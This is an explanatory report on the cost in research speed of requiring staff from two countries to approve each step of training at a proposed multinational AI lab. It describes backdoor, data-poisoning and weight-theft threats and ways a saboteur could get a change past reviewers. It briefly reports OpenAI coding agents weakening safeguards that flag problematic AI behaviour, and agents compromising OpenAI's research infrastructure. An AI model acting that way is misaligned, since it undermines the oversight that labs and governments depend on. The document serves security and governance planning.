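# Cross-national approval of AI training steps: what it costs in speed and which steps need it

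## What would it mean for two countries to approve each step of AI training?

Cross-national sign-off is a rule for a laboratory that several governments run together. It requires someone from another member state to approve a piece of work before it takes effect. For example, a Dutch researcher might find thousands of near-identical files in a dataset of computer code, delete the duplicates and add new material. An ordinary AI company might start using the new version that afternoon. Under cross-national sign-off, a colleague from another country, such as Canada, must first check what was removed and added, then approve the change. The researcher has to wait if that colleague is busy or asleep.

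The case for such a rule is that governments in a shared project only partly trust one another. An AI model learns its behaviour from data, so anyone who edits the data can change how the model behaves. A researcher may answer to a government at home as well as to the laboratory.

### The joint lab, so far a proposal

In a joint lab, several governments work together to develop one frontier AI system, meaning a system among the most capable general-purpose ones of its time. As of December 2026, no such lab exists. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's press release, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will be an open, non-profit research lab with more than €1 billion to start. The participating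 countries also plan to give it 100 million hours of computing on AI chips a year, equivalent to running about 11,400 chips nonstop.

So far, EFAI has only a launch and a budget. The Commission has promised to speed up approval of its legal form, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start. EFAI may not become a joint lab in the full sense. Telecompaper describes it as working on frontier models, while the press release emphasizes long-term research beyond today's language models. If "open" comes to mean that EFAI publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody would need to steal them, but tampering would matter just as much.

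Researchers have sketched larger versions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies as one of four institutions for frontier AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, is far more detailed. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than humans can. MacAskill's project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could decide most matters alone, because they need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the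 agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and split them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock the model until six of the nine agreed.

MacAskill presents this as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The note also lists two drawbacks of joining a multinational project instead of going it alone. More bureaucracy could let competitors pull ahead, and more actors could make the project harder to secure. Any sign-off rule has to trade one against the other, since the obvious way to secure a project with many actors is to add bureaucracy. The voting rules do not settle the matter, because they bind governments, while one or more companies would do the training under contract. A vote among nine governments would not control what a company engineer changes in a dataset.

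*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes step-by-step approval in more detail, though for a project that the US government runs by itself. A board of technical experts votes before the main training run, again after it, before staff start using the model internally, and whenever the model is to gain new permissions. Each time, the technical team has to argue that going ahead is safe, and a supermajority of the board has to agree. No other country has to approve these steps, but two countries designing a joint process would also have to choose which steps should stop for formal approval.

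None of this is close to happening at full scale. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a global development project would require a perhaps unprecedented degree of coordination between states. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) focuses on securing access to foreign frontier systems because a successful European project would be so expensive. Any estimate of how much sign-off would slow a joint lab therefore has to combine measurements from other settings with assumptions about how they fit together.

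### Tampering and theft

Tampering means changing the model in secret. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, separate sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. The simplest kind of subversion is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a certain trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound software for everyone except one government's contractors. A model with a secret loyalty would need no trigger and would look for ways to serve its hidden master, though Banerjee and Aarne think current models cannot yet do this. Outsiders can attempt a backdoor by planting text on public websites, and as few as 250 documents have been enough in experiments, but they cannot control whether their text survives the filters. An insider can read the filters first. Most of the data for the later stages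 of training comes from private sources, so attacking those stages generally requires an insider. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders a moderately likely threat and nation-states the most likely, and note that the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. A joint lab whose members send their own staff has this overlap from the start.

Stealing a model's weights means copying computer files, so the original is unchanged and the owner may notice nothing. The thief can then run the model without having paid to train it, or retrain it without its safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that companies may be unable to protect their weights from determined states without a government's help. A joint lab would have governments involved, but one of them may be the thief. The Forethought plan to split up the weights guards against theft by a member, specifically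 the United States, which would host half of the computing.

Sign-off works against both threats only when someone has to ask for permission. A reviewer can refuse an edit to a dataset or a request to copy the weights. Sign-off doesn't stop a hacker who breaks in, or text that a stranger planted on the web years ago and that is collected with the rest of the training data.

### Three rules against the lone insider

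Organisations that guard secrets or money have long had rules to keep one person from doing serious damage alone. One such rule, separation of duties, divides a task so that nobody controls all of it. For example, one engineer writes the filter that removes junk from the training data, and another installs it. The second engineer doesn't have to judge the first one's work, but the first can't install a doctored filter without help.

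Two-person integrity is an access rule under which nobody is ever alone with sensitive material. When a technician replaces a drive that holds model weights, a second authorised person watches in the machine room. That person must know enough to recognise a wrong move, but has no say in whether the drive needed replacing.

Under full dual control, a training step cannot take effect until staff from two member states have each examined and approved it. For example, a German engineer and a Japanese engineer each read a change to the training code and check the test results, and the computing cluster will not load the new code until both have approved it. This is the strictest form of cross-national sign-off. Looser forms range down to a single foreign colleague who skims a summary and clicks "approve".

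Cross-national sign-off differs from separation of duties and two-person integrity in requiring approvers from different countries. Two employees of the same ministry can satisfy either of those rules, so neither helps if the ministry ordered the tampering. Banerjee and Aarne already recommend that several parties authorise changes to datasets, updates to data filters and the deployment of a model, but they are writing about American developers, where those parties would mostly be colleagues. Under full dual control, a saboteur would have to find an accomplice who serves a different government or get the change past an honest reviewer. Getting past the reviewer is probably easier, so the protection depends on how carefully reviewers examine each change.

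AI agents complicate cross-national approval because they have no nationality. Banerjee and Aarne mention that the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had AI write all of his code contributions in December 2025. An agent's work presumably counts as the work of whoever started it, so someone from another country would still have to approve a change that a Korean researcher's agent wrote.

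### From small experiments to finished weights

"Each step of training" covers very different kinds of work, and different people do it.

AI training begins with small experiments. Researchers train small models, or run short trials on part of the data, to compare settings, find bugs, or see what gets worse when they remove one component. They change code and data constantly, and most of what they try goes no further. They transfer the few changes that help, whether code, data or a model, from experimental use into the main training run, a step called promotion.

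Meanwhile, data engineers collect text, code and images from the web, suppliers and the output of other models. They also write the filters that remove spam, duplicates and planted material. A single change to a filter can affect everything that passes through it. Once the small experiments have shown what works, a few senior researchers decide the final data mixture, which is the list of datasets in the run and the share given to each.

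Engineers then launch the main run, called pre-training, which uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. They restart it when hardware fails and sometimes adjust a setting midway, such as how much each new batch of data changes the model.

The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. In the next stage, post-training, other researchers write example answers and build reward models. A reward model is a second model that scores the main model's outputs, and reinforcement learning then trains the main model to produce outputs that score well. Anyone who adjusts the reward model therefore changes how the main model learns to behave, and perhaps what goals it acquires. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet the data at this stage less carefully than they vet text from the web.

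Evaluators test the model for ability, dangerous skills and signs of tampering. They change the tests and the pass marks but not the model. Even so, an evaluator can let a corrupted model through by quietly removing the test that would have caught it.

Throughout training, software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in training, and engineers choose which copy to continue from. The danger is that somebody trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers sign each checkpoint cryptographically so that a substitute can be detected. The last step is weight export, which means copying the weights out of the protected computing cluster, perhaps to another data centre that will serve users. A manager asks for the copy and infrastructure staff make it. In practice the steps overlap, because teams evaluate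 models and save checkpoints throughout and never stop running small experiments.

### Before or after

A lab can check a step before or after it takes effect. Approval in advance can stop a bad change before it does anything, but every change has to wait for approval, including the great majority that nobody had reason to fear. With review afterwards, the change takes effect at once, and the system records it for somebody to examine later. Banerjee and Aarne want a log of every modification and filter applied to the data, so that investigators who discover poisoned data can work out where it came in. Hastings-Woodhouse gives an internal audit team the related job of checking that the project follows its own safety rules.

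The value of the later check depends on whether anyone can still undo the damage. Suppose the Dutch researcher's edit went in without approval on Monday and a reviewer finds a problem on Thursday. If the main run has not started, the lab restores the old dataset and loses very little. If the problem is found only after the model has trained on the edited dataset for a month, the lab has to return to an earlier checkpoint and pay for that month of computing again. Once weights have left the cluster, a later check comes too late because the lab cannot undo that step.

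Hastings-Woodhouse applies similar reasoning to the board's votes, with simple majorities for decisions that the project can reverse and supermajorities for those it may not be able to. The same design makes it much easier to stop training than to start it. Any member of the technical staff may halt a training run immediately, and only a longer pause needs senior approval. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that this leaves some room for sabotage in the name of safety, but a joint lab would do well to copy it, because otherwise an engineer who was worried about a run would need both countries' approval to stop it.

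A joint lab could sort changes by risk instead of requiring a signature on all of them or none. A risk tier is a class of changes that all get the same level of approval, and four tiers would cover the lab's work. In the logged tier, a change takes effect immediately and leaves a record for later review. In the peer-reviewed tier, one colleague of any nationality approves it first. The dual-control tier requires full dual control, and the board-level tier sends the decision to representatives of the member governments.

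Requiring two countries to approve every experiment, code change and data edit would be the easiest rule to write, and perhaps the easiest for wary governments to agree on. How much would it slow research? Which steps could skip the second country's approval without letting an insider from one country corrupt or steal the model?

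## How many changes would need approval, and how long does one approval take?

How much cross-national approval slows AI training depends on how often approval is needed and how long it takes. AI companies now publish figures on the pace of their research, and those figures are rising fast. Software engineers have timed code reviews for decades, though mostly for code written by people.

### Most of the computing goes to exploration

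The final training run, which produces the model that customers use, takes a small part of an AI company's research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share at three companies for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and 9.6% of that paid for the final runs of models it released. At two much smaller Chinese companies, the share was 22.6% of $141 million (MiniMax) and 12.3% of $216 million (Z.ai). The rest went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic data (training material that other models generate), basic research, and models that were never released.

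The Chinese companies' totals come from the documents they filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs. They divided the number of calculations used to train each model by the chips' speed in practice, which is always below their full speed, and multiplied the resulting hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. MiniMax's figure is the least certain because about 40% of its final-run spending is for one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

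These are shares of spending, and exploration's share of approvals would probably be even larger. One decision to launch a final run can commit a lab to many millions of dollars of computing, with a modest number of restarts and adjustments along the way. A small experiment may cost a few thousand dollars, but it would need its own approval under a rule that covers everything. If OpenAI's exploratory experiments in 2024 cost $10,000 each on average, a figure chosen only for illustration, the roughly $4.5 billion spent outside the final runs would have paid for about 450,000 of them, or more than 1,200 a day. At $100,000 each, it would have paid for about 120 a day. The actual number at either price would be lower, because some of the money was spent on other things. Even so, most requests for a second country's signature would concern work that never reaches the final model.

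A joint lab that aimed for the frontier would probably divide its computing much as OpenAI did. Denain and Wu suggest that companies further back can explore less because they can copy what already works for the leaders. The evidence for this is thin, since MiniMax fits the idea but Z.ai doesn't. If Denain and Wu are right, a joint lab that was content to follow the leaders would have fewer experiments to approve.

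### What AI companies report about their pace

Since 2024 the volume of work has grown quickly, mainly because of AI agents, which write code and run experiments on a researcher's instructions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each being eight hours of one agent running) for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The number of experiments per active experimenter in August was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, even though new security restrictions held back some training that month. OpenAI adds that it had much more computing power by then, so agents don't explain all of the increase.

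OpenAI published newer figures in November, and use of agents was still rising. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, up 62% from September and from a little over $600 in mid-August. Some of the increase may reflect a switch to more expensive models. Agents also finished more tasks without human intervention. Between March and October, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better agents may not explain all of the improvement.

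For a joint lab, the agents' growing independence matters as much as their output. When an agent finishes a task alone, the reviewer may be the first person to see the result, and so has reason to check it carefully. OpenAI said in an October incident report that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour, as EconoTimes also notes.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer merged (added to the shared code) eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code in May. By September Claude's share was over 90%, and Anthropic put code per engineer for the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. This figure measures the amount of code, although a Brazilian news report, TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do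 código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), calls it a 45-fold gain in productivity. The jump from eight to 45 times in a single quarter is so steep that the two figures may not count quite the same thing.

Software developers outside AI companies also have more code to handle. Anthropic cites figures from GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects. Developers there saved about one billion changes in 2025. By mid-2026 they were saving 275 million a week, a pace of roughly 14 billion a year.

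### What the figures leave out

None of these figures is a count of changes, which is what a sign-off rule would apply to. An engineer who produces eight times as many lines may be making eight times as many changes, or the same number of changes that are each eight times as long. More changes would mean more requests for approval, while longer changes would mean more reading for each request. The figures also don't separate out edits to datasets, which would need approval too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing. By the company's own estimate, Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but a government planning a joint lab could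 not use that estimate to work out how many reviewers to hire.

The figures are also weak evidence of how fast research itself is moving. Anthropic calls its eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks that was somewhat too high as well. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) cites a paper by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, which found that AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of software releases. Another option is to measure how quickly AI models are improving, but METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, notes that this measure always lags, because an improvement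 shows only once a model has it. Researchers would also have to separate AI's contribution from those of human researchers and extra computing.

Useless code still adds to the number of changes that need approval, though, because a reviewer has to read a change before knowing that it is useless. A saboteur might welcome a large number of such changes.

### Review is already a bottleneck

Anthropic has run into this problem with no foreign governments involved. As its staff pushed more code, human code review became "a new bottleneck". Anthropic connects this to Amdahl's law, the computing principle that however much one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit the whole. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review. If AI makes the writing eight times faster, the total falls from five hours to one and a half. At 45 times faster, the total is still about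 65 minutes, because the review still takes an hour. Full dual control would lengthen the part of the process that AI doesn't speed up.

Anthropic has partly automated code review by having Claude check each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. In a test on past changes, the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot. The engineers who wrote the code had missed all of those bugs. A joint lab would surely want a similar tool, which might save human reviewers a good deal of time.

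The tool would not replace the second country's signature, however. It would have missed about two-thirds of those bugs, which were presumably honest mistakes. A saboteur with access to the same tool could keep rewriting a harmful change until it passed. The member states would also have to agree on whose model to use and who may alter it.

Good measurements of how long people take to review AI-written code are still scarce, and some of the numbers come from companies that sell review tools. The better evidence on waiting times predates AI agents.

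### Four hours at Google, a day across time zones

*Modern Code Review*, a case study of Google, used 12 interviews, a survey with 44 respondents and the logs of 9 million changes reviewed from 2014 to 2016. The median change got through its entire review in under four hours, though the slower half could take much longer. Google was unusually quick compared with the chip company AMD, the Chrome OS project and three Microsoft projects, for which the study quotes earlier medians of about 15 to 20 hours.

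Google's changes were also easy to review. The median one altered 24 lines, and most had a single reviewer, typically a colleague who already knew the code. An AI agent, by contrast, can produce a change of several thousand lines in a morning. Four hours is therefore a reasonable estimate for one approval at a joint lab that organises its reviewing well and keeps its changes small, but optimistic for a lab that does neither.

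Time differences can also delay approval, since reviewers in other countries may be asleep. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has contributors around the world, and many of its reviewers work on US Pacific time. Its advice page *Minimizing Review Lag Across Time Zones* warns that one round of review can take up to 24 hours when the author of a change lives in another time zone. That figure comes from experience and is not a measured average, but simple arithmetic gives a similar one.

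If a researcher in Amsterdam and a reviewer in San Francisco, nine hours behind, both work from nine to five, the reviewer starts at 6 p.m. Amsterdam time, after the researcher has finished for the day. The researcher therefore gets the answer to a request at nine the next morning, 16 to 24 hours after making it, or 20 hours on average if requests are spread evenly over the working day. Each further round adds 24 hours, so a change that the reviewer sends back once takes 44 hours on average, and longer if a weekend intervenes.

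AI agents can shorten the wait because they can start work as soon as approval arrives, even outside office hours. A request from Amsterdam would then wait about five hours on average for the San Francisco reviewer's day to begin, plus however long the reviewer took to reach it. A request from San Francisco would wait 11 hours on average for the Amsterdam reviewer's day to begin, because the San Francisco working day ends at 2 a.m. in Amsterdam.

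Chromium suggests several ways to avoid a round of review, and some would suit a joint lab. One is for a reviewer who dislikes something to propose an acceptable alternative at once. If the reviewer only objects, 48 hours can pass before the author can ask what the reviewer would prefer, and the reply takes another 24.

Two of Chromium's other suggestions would defeat the purpose of full dual control. Chromium encourages reviewers to approve a change with only minor faults and trust the author to fix them afterwards. In a joint lab, that would let an insider alter the change after the foreign reviewer had approved it. Chromium also suggests that a distant reviewer approve the general approach and leave the details to someone in the author's time zone. But a backdoor would be in the details, and the nearby colleague may well work for the same government as the author. A joint lab could still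 keep part of the benefit if its software let the author make small corrections and then showed the distant reviewer only the lines that had changed. The next round would then be quick to read, though it wouldn't start any sooner.

### Does distance itself slow people down?

Working apart may slow people down for reasons besides time zones. The best-known measurement comes from James Herbsleb and Audris Mockus, in *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (2003). They used a survey and records of software changes to study developers at Lucent Technologies, a maker of telephone equipment. Changes that involved several sites took about two and a half times as long to complete as similar changes made at one site. Herbsleb and Mockus repeated the analysis of change records in another organisation, with a different product and different sites,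 and confirmed their main findings.

They attributed the delay in work across sites to the larger number of people involved. The more people a change involved, the longer it took. Full dual control deliberately adds people to every change, so some of the delay might remain even if all the reviewers sat in one building.

Still, the 2.5 ratio is not a good estimate of how much approval would slow a joint lab. Lucent's developers were making changes together across sites, which takes much more discussion than approving a change that somebody else has finished. The changes also weren't assigned to one site or several at random, so those that needed several sites may have been harder in ways that the records didn't show.

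Other studies have found that distance does little or no harm. In *Global Software Development in the FreeBSD Project* (2006), Diomidis Spinellis studied an operating system maintained by more than 350 developers around the world. Using the developers' locations and records of code changes and reported problems, Spinellis found that spreading the work over several places had a negligible effect on productivity and code quality. In *Global Software Development and Delay* (2008), Thanh Nguyen, Timo Wolf and Daniela Damian studied the large international team that built IBM's Jazz, a set of tools for software teams. They found that distance slowed the team's communication and completion of tasks less than earlier research had suggested.

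Working from different locations also seems to do little harm to software quality. In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (2009), Christian Bird and colleagues compared the parts of Microsoft's Windows Vista that teams in one place built with the parts that geographically distributed teams built. The difference in failures after release was negligible, and it shrank further when they adjusted for the number of developers.

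These projects had advantages that a joint lab might lack. No one in these studies had to consider whether a colleague's government was behind a change. FreeBSD's trusted developers can generally add changes on their own authority, so they don't have to wait for approval from someone in a distant time zone. IBM's team was building tools for the kind of collaboration it was doing. Microsoft's developers all worked for one company, and their reviewers were looking for mistakes.

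They do show that people in different countries can work together quickly if they don't have to wait for each other. A joint lab could avoid such waits by posting reviewers from several member states at each site. A Canadian reviewer who works in Amsterdam is awake when a Dutch researcher needs an answer. The wait might then be closer to Google's four hours than to Chromium's 24, but the lab would have to persuade many skilled people to move abroad.

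### Numbers for an imaginary lab

A joint lab with about 1,000 researchers and engineers might, with their agents, make 5,000 changes each working day, counting experiments, code changes and data edits. That number is an assumption, but older figures give a sense of scale. In the Google study, the median developer submitted about three changes a week. If that rose eightfold, matching the growth in code per engineer that Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026, each person would make 24 changes a week. That is about five per working day, or 5,000 for the lab. Anthropic's later multiple of 45 would give 27 a day per person and 27,000 for the lab. Both multiples measure code rather than changes, so either result could be well off.

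Ten minutes of review per change is also an assumption, and probably a low one. Developers at Google spent a median of 2.6 hours a week on review and reviewed a median of about four changes, which suggests nearly 40 minutes each. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate, but it is far above ten minutes. Ten minutes is plausible only if many of the 5,000 changes are tiny, such as one new setting in a small experiment. Looking for sabotage should also take longer than looking for bugs.

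If reviewers approve the change in the first round, the wait is four hours when they keep the same working hours as the author and 24 hours when they are on the other side of the world.

| Input | Value | Measured or assumed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that need approval | 5,000 per working day | Assumed | About 1,000 staff making five changes a day each |
| Reviewing time per change | 10 minutes for each reviewer | Assumed | Google's figures suggest closer to 40 minutes |
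| Wait with shared working hours | 4 hours | Measured at Google, assumed for a joint lab | Upper bound on the median in *Modern Code Review*, from 2014 to 2016 |
| Wait across distant time zones | 24 hours | Assumed | Upper end of Chromium's warning for one round |
| Rounds of review per change | 1 | Assumed | Each further round across distant time zones adds about 24 hours |

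## How much research speed would be lost if everything needed approval?

Requiring approval for every change would slow a joint lab in two ways. People would spend hours reviewing, and work would stop until they finished. The lab could hire more people to do the reviews, but the waiting is harder to reduce with money and probably slows research more.

### Hundreds of reviewers

The imaginary lab has 1,000 researchers and engineers, who make 5,000 changes each working day. At ten minutes per change, review takes 833 hours a day. If a full-time reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day (another assumption), the lab needs about 139 reviewers, each handling 36 changes a day. This assumes that the author's own approval counts for one country and that one foreign reviewer approves for a second. If two countries besides the author's must approve, the lab needs about 278 reviewers.

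These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each review takes ten minutes. If reviews took about 40 minutes, as Google's records suggest, requiring one foreign signature per change would take about 556 full-time reviewers, and requiring two would take 1,111, more than the lab's whole research staff. If each person made 27 changes a day, as Anthropic's later figures might imply, even ten-minute reviews would take 750 people.

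The lab could instead spread the reviewing across all its researchers. Each would spend 50 minutes a day, or a little over four hours a week, reviewing other people's changes, compared with the 2.6 hours a week that was typical at Google. Ordinary labs already do some of this, since colleagues read one another's code. The extra work would come mainly from reviewing experiments and data edits, which ordinary labs probably review much less.

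Reviewing an AI agent's work can take a long time and still preserve most of the time the agent saves. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. A foreign reviewer would need about 22 working days to check 800 fixes at ten minutes each, or about four months at 40 minutes each.

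### What waiting does to work done in sequence

Much research consists of steps that depend on each other. A researcher changes a setting in a small model, trains it overnight, reads the result in the morning and decides what to try next. Call the time for one such cycle T. If a share p of the cycles needs approval, and each approval takes w hours to arrive, the average cycle lengthens from T to T + pw. Throughput, the number of cycles completed in a given time, falls to

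T / (T + pw)

of what it was before. When the rule covers everything, p is 1, and the loss depends only on how long the wait is compared with the cycle.

If a researcher's cycle lasts 24 hours and the reviewer keeps the same working hours, Google's four-hour wait lengthens each cycle to 28 hours, and the researcher completes 14% fewer cycles. If the reviewer is on the other side of the world and the answer takes 24 hours, each cycle takes twice as long and the researcher completes 50% fewer. An AI agent that finishes a cycle in one hour would complete 80% fewer even with the four-hour wait, because each cycle would take five hours.

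All three cases probably underestimate the loss. The formula needs the average wait, but Google's figure is a median, and a few reviews that take days can pull the average well above it. The cases also assume that reviewers approve everything in the first round. If a distant reviewer sent back one change in three, and each of those took another 24 hours, the average wait would be 32 hours and the loss would rise from 50% to 57%.

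The agent's 80% loss also assumes that a reviewer is available at any hour. If the reviewers all work in the same time zone, nobody approves steps overnight. If an approval takes four office hours, an agent that could have completed 24 cycles in a day completes one or two, a loss of more than 90%.

### The same wait costs more when research is faster

Amdahl's law applies to waiting for approval. If each experiment in a chain must wait four hours for approval, the chain can't run more than six experiments a day, however fast the work gets.

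In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to find out why. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the one responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, where a person would have needed two or three days. Anthropic doesn't give the number of settings, but suppose there were ten and each test needed a four-hour approval. The approvals would have added 40 hours, so Claude would have taken roughly as long as a person working without them.

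Research as a whole hasn't sped up as much as coding. In a 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per engineer implies for researchers' total output. Kwa assumed that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI. If AI sped up nothing else, and each line of code were worth as much as before, researchers would be about 2.8 times as productive. Kwa lowered this to roughly 2.5 to allow for wordier and less useful code, but noted that others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

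If research cycles became 2.5 times shorter, a 24-hour cycle would take 9.6 hours, and the same four-hour wait for approval would reduce throughput by 29% instead of 14%. Not every cycle will shrink this much, because AI can prepare an experiment faster but the chips may still need 20 hours to run it. A wait reduces throughput by a smaller percentage when runs are long.

### The queue

So far the wait has been a fixed number, but it also depends on how busy the reviewers are. Little's law, a result from queueing theory that John Little proved in 1961, gives the size of the backlog. The average number of items waiting (L) equals the rate at which new items arrive (λ) times the average time each one waits (W), or L = λW (Little and Graves, *Little's Law*, 2008).

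At 5,000 changes a day, a wait of half a working day means that 2,500 changes are awaiting approval at any moment, or two and a half for every member of staff. A wait of a full day means 5,000. While a change to the training code waits, other people's changes to the same code go through, so its author may have to rewrite it and request approval again.

Managers can also use the law in reverse, as an easy way to predict delays from the size of the backlog. If 10,000 changes are waiting and reviewers clear 5,000 a day, a new request will wait about two days.

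What makes a backlog grow is that requests don't arrive evenly. A reviewer can't use a quiet hour to get ahead on changes that nobody has written yet, but a busy hour leaves work that spills into the next. The closer reviewers are to full capacity, the less spare time they have to catch up. Under the standard assumptions, in which requests arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average, a change waits

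ρ / (1 − ρ)

average review times before a lone reviewer starts on it, where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that is taken up. At 80% load that is four review times, or 40 minutes if a review takes ten. At 90% it is nine, and at 95% it is 19, or more than three hours. At 100% the queue never stops growing.

So 139 reviewers would be too few, because they would have no spare time. The lab would need about 174 to keep them busy 80% of the time, or 146 for 95%.

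The reviewing body would also have to keep hiring reviewers. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures use by its cost at list prices. If the number of changes also doubled every month, reviewers at 80% load would reach full capacity in about ten days. The number of changes probably grows more slowly than spending on agents, but even then 20% spare capacity would not last long.

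### Large pools and small ones

Changes wait far less when a large group of reviewers shares one queue than when there is a lone reviewer, because somebody is usually free. Under the same assumptions and 95% load, the average wait is 19 times the length of a review with one reviewer, less than twice the length with ten, and about a tenth of the length with a hundred. If all 146 reviewers could handle any change, the average wait in the queue would be less than a minute.

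Google's four hours must therefore have come mostly from other delays, such as reviewers fitting reviews around their own work and authors taking time to answer comments. A joint lab with full-time reviewers might cut the wait to half an hour. The loss would then be 2% for the researcher with a 24-hour cycle and 33% for the agent with a one-hour cycle. Having members in Europe, North America and Asia could even help, since someone would be awake at any hour to take the next request.

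But the pool is never that large in practice, because someone who can judge a change to a reward model may not be able to judge a filter on web text. The nationality rule divides the specialists further, and its effect depends on how the member states write it. If a reviewer from any other state can approve a change, a lab with nine equal members loses only a ninth of its reviewers for each change. If the rule sends each change to one particular country, nine countries and eight specialities would split 146 reviewers into 72 groups of about two. With two reviewers at 95% load, a change waits about nine times as long as a review takes, and if one of them is ill, the other has nearly twice the work that one person can do.

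With only two member states, an imbalance in how many changes each state's staff make is enough to block the lab. Suppose each state supplies 73 reviewers, but staff from the first make 60% of the changes. The second state's reviewers must review all of those, 14% more than they can handle, so their queue grows every day. The first state's reviewers are idle about a quarter of the time, but the rule forbids them to help.

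Real queues would probably be worse than these figures suggest. The figures assume that requests arrive at random, but agents working overnight would leave a pile of them for the morning, and one change of several thousand lines can delay dozens of small ones. Tired reviewers might also shorten the queue by approving requests without reading them, which no formula covers. That would keep the lab fast but remove the protection that approval is meant to provide.

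### Working on something else in the meantime

Researchers work on something else while a request is pending, so the losses above apply in full only to work that has to happen in order.

A researcher with a 24-hour experiment cycle and a 24-hour wait for approval can complete as many experiments as before by alternating between two unrelated lines of work. With a one-hour cycle and a four-hour wait, it takes five agents, each on a separate problem, to match the output of one agent that doesn't have to wait. Starting more agents is easy, and OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more at once.

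Depending on the time of day, a wait for approval may also cause no delay. A researcher who asks at ten in the morning and gets approval at two in the afternoon can still run a 12-hour experiment before the next morning. A request made at three in the afternoon might not be approved in time for an overnight run, which would delay the work by a whole day. Researchers would soon learn to ask early. They would also ask for approval before the previous result was in, or bundle 50 small experiments into one request. Bundling saves time for everyone, but it also gives a saboteur more experiments to hide something among.

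None of this speeds up work that has to be done in sequence. If a team needs 30 one-day experiments in a row to fix a fault in its training method, the work takes 30 days without approvals, 35 days with four-hour waits and 60 days with 24-hour waits. The team may do other useful work while it waits. But if the main training run can't start until the fault is fixed, the experiments are on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the finishing date, and 24-hour waits delay the run by a month.

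Waiting may also do less harm because labs are short of chips as well as researchers' time. When a lab has more ideas than chips to test them on, an experiment that waits for approval might have had to wait for chips anyway. Kwa cites a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of AI progress is proportional to the speed of research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. Under this rule, halving researchers' speed without changing computing power would leave progress at 68% of its original pace (0.5 to the power 0.55), a loss of 32%.

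Greenblatt's exponents are an informed guess about what happens when AI speeds researchers up, and they are even less certain when applied to a slowdown. Using them also means assuming that computing is equally valuable whatever it runs. If approvals delayed the most promising experiments while the chips ran less promising ones, the true loss would be larger than estimated.

### OpenAI's restrictions in 2026

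A later security incident at OpenAI gives some idea of how chip use changes when controls hold up planned work. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that ran training software in containers (sealed-off environments on its computers). It later restored the service with significant new restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened and tested its security. The computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply as teams adapted their work to the new restrictions.

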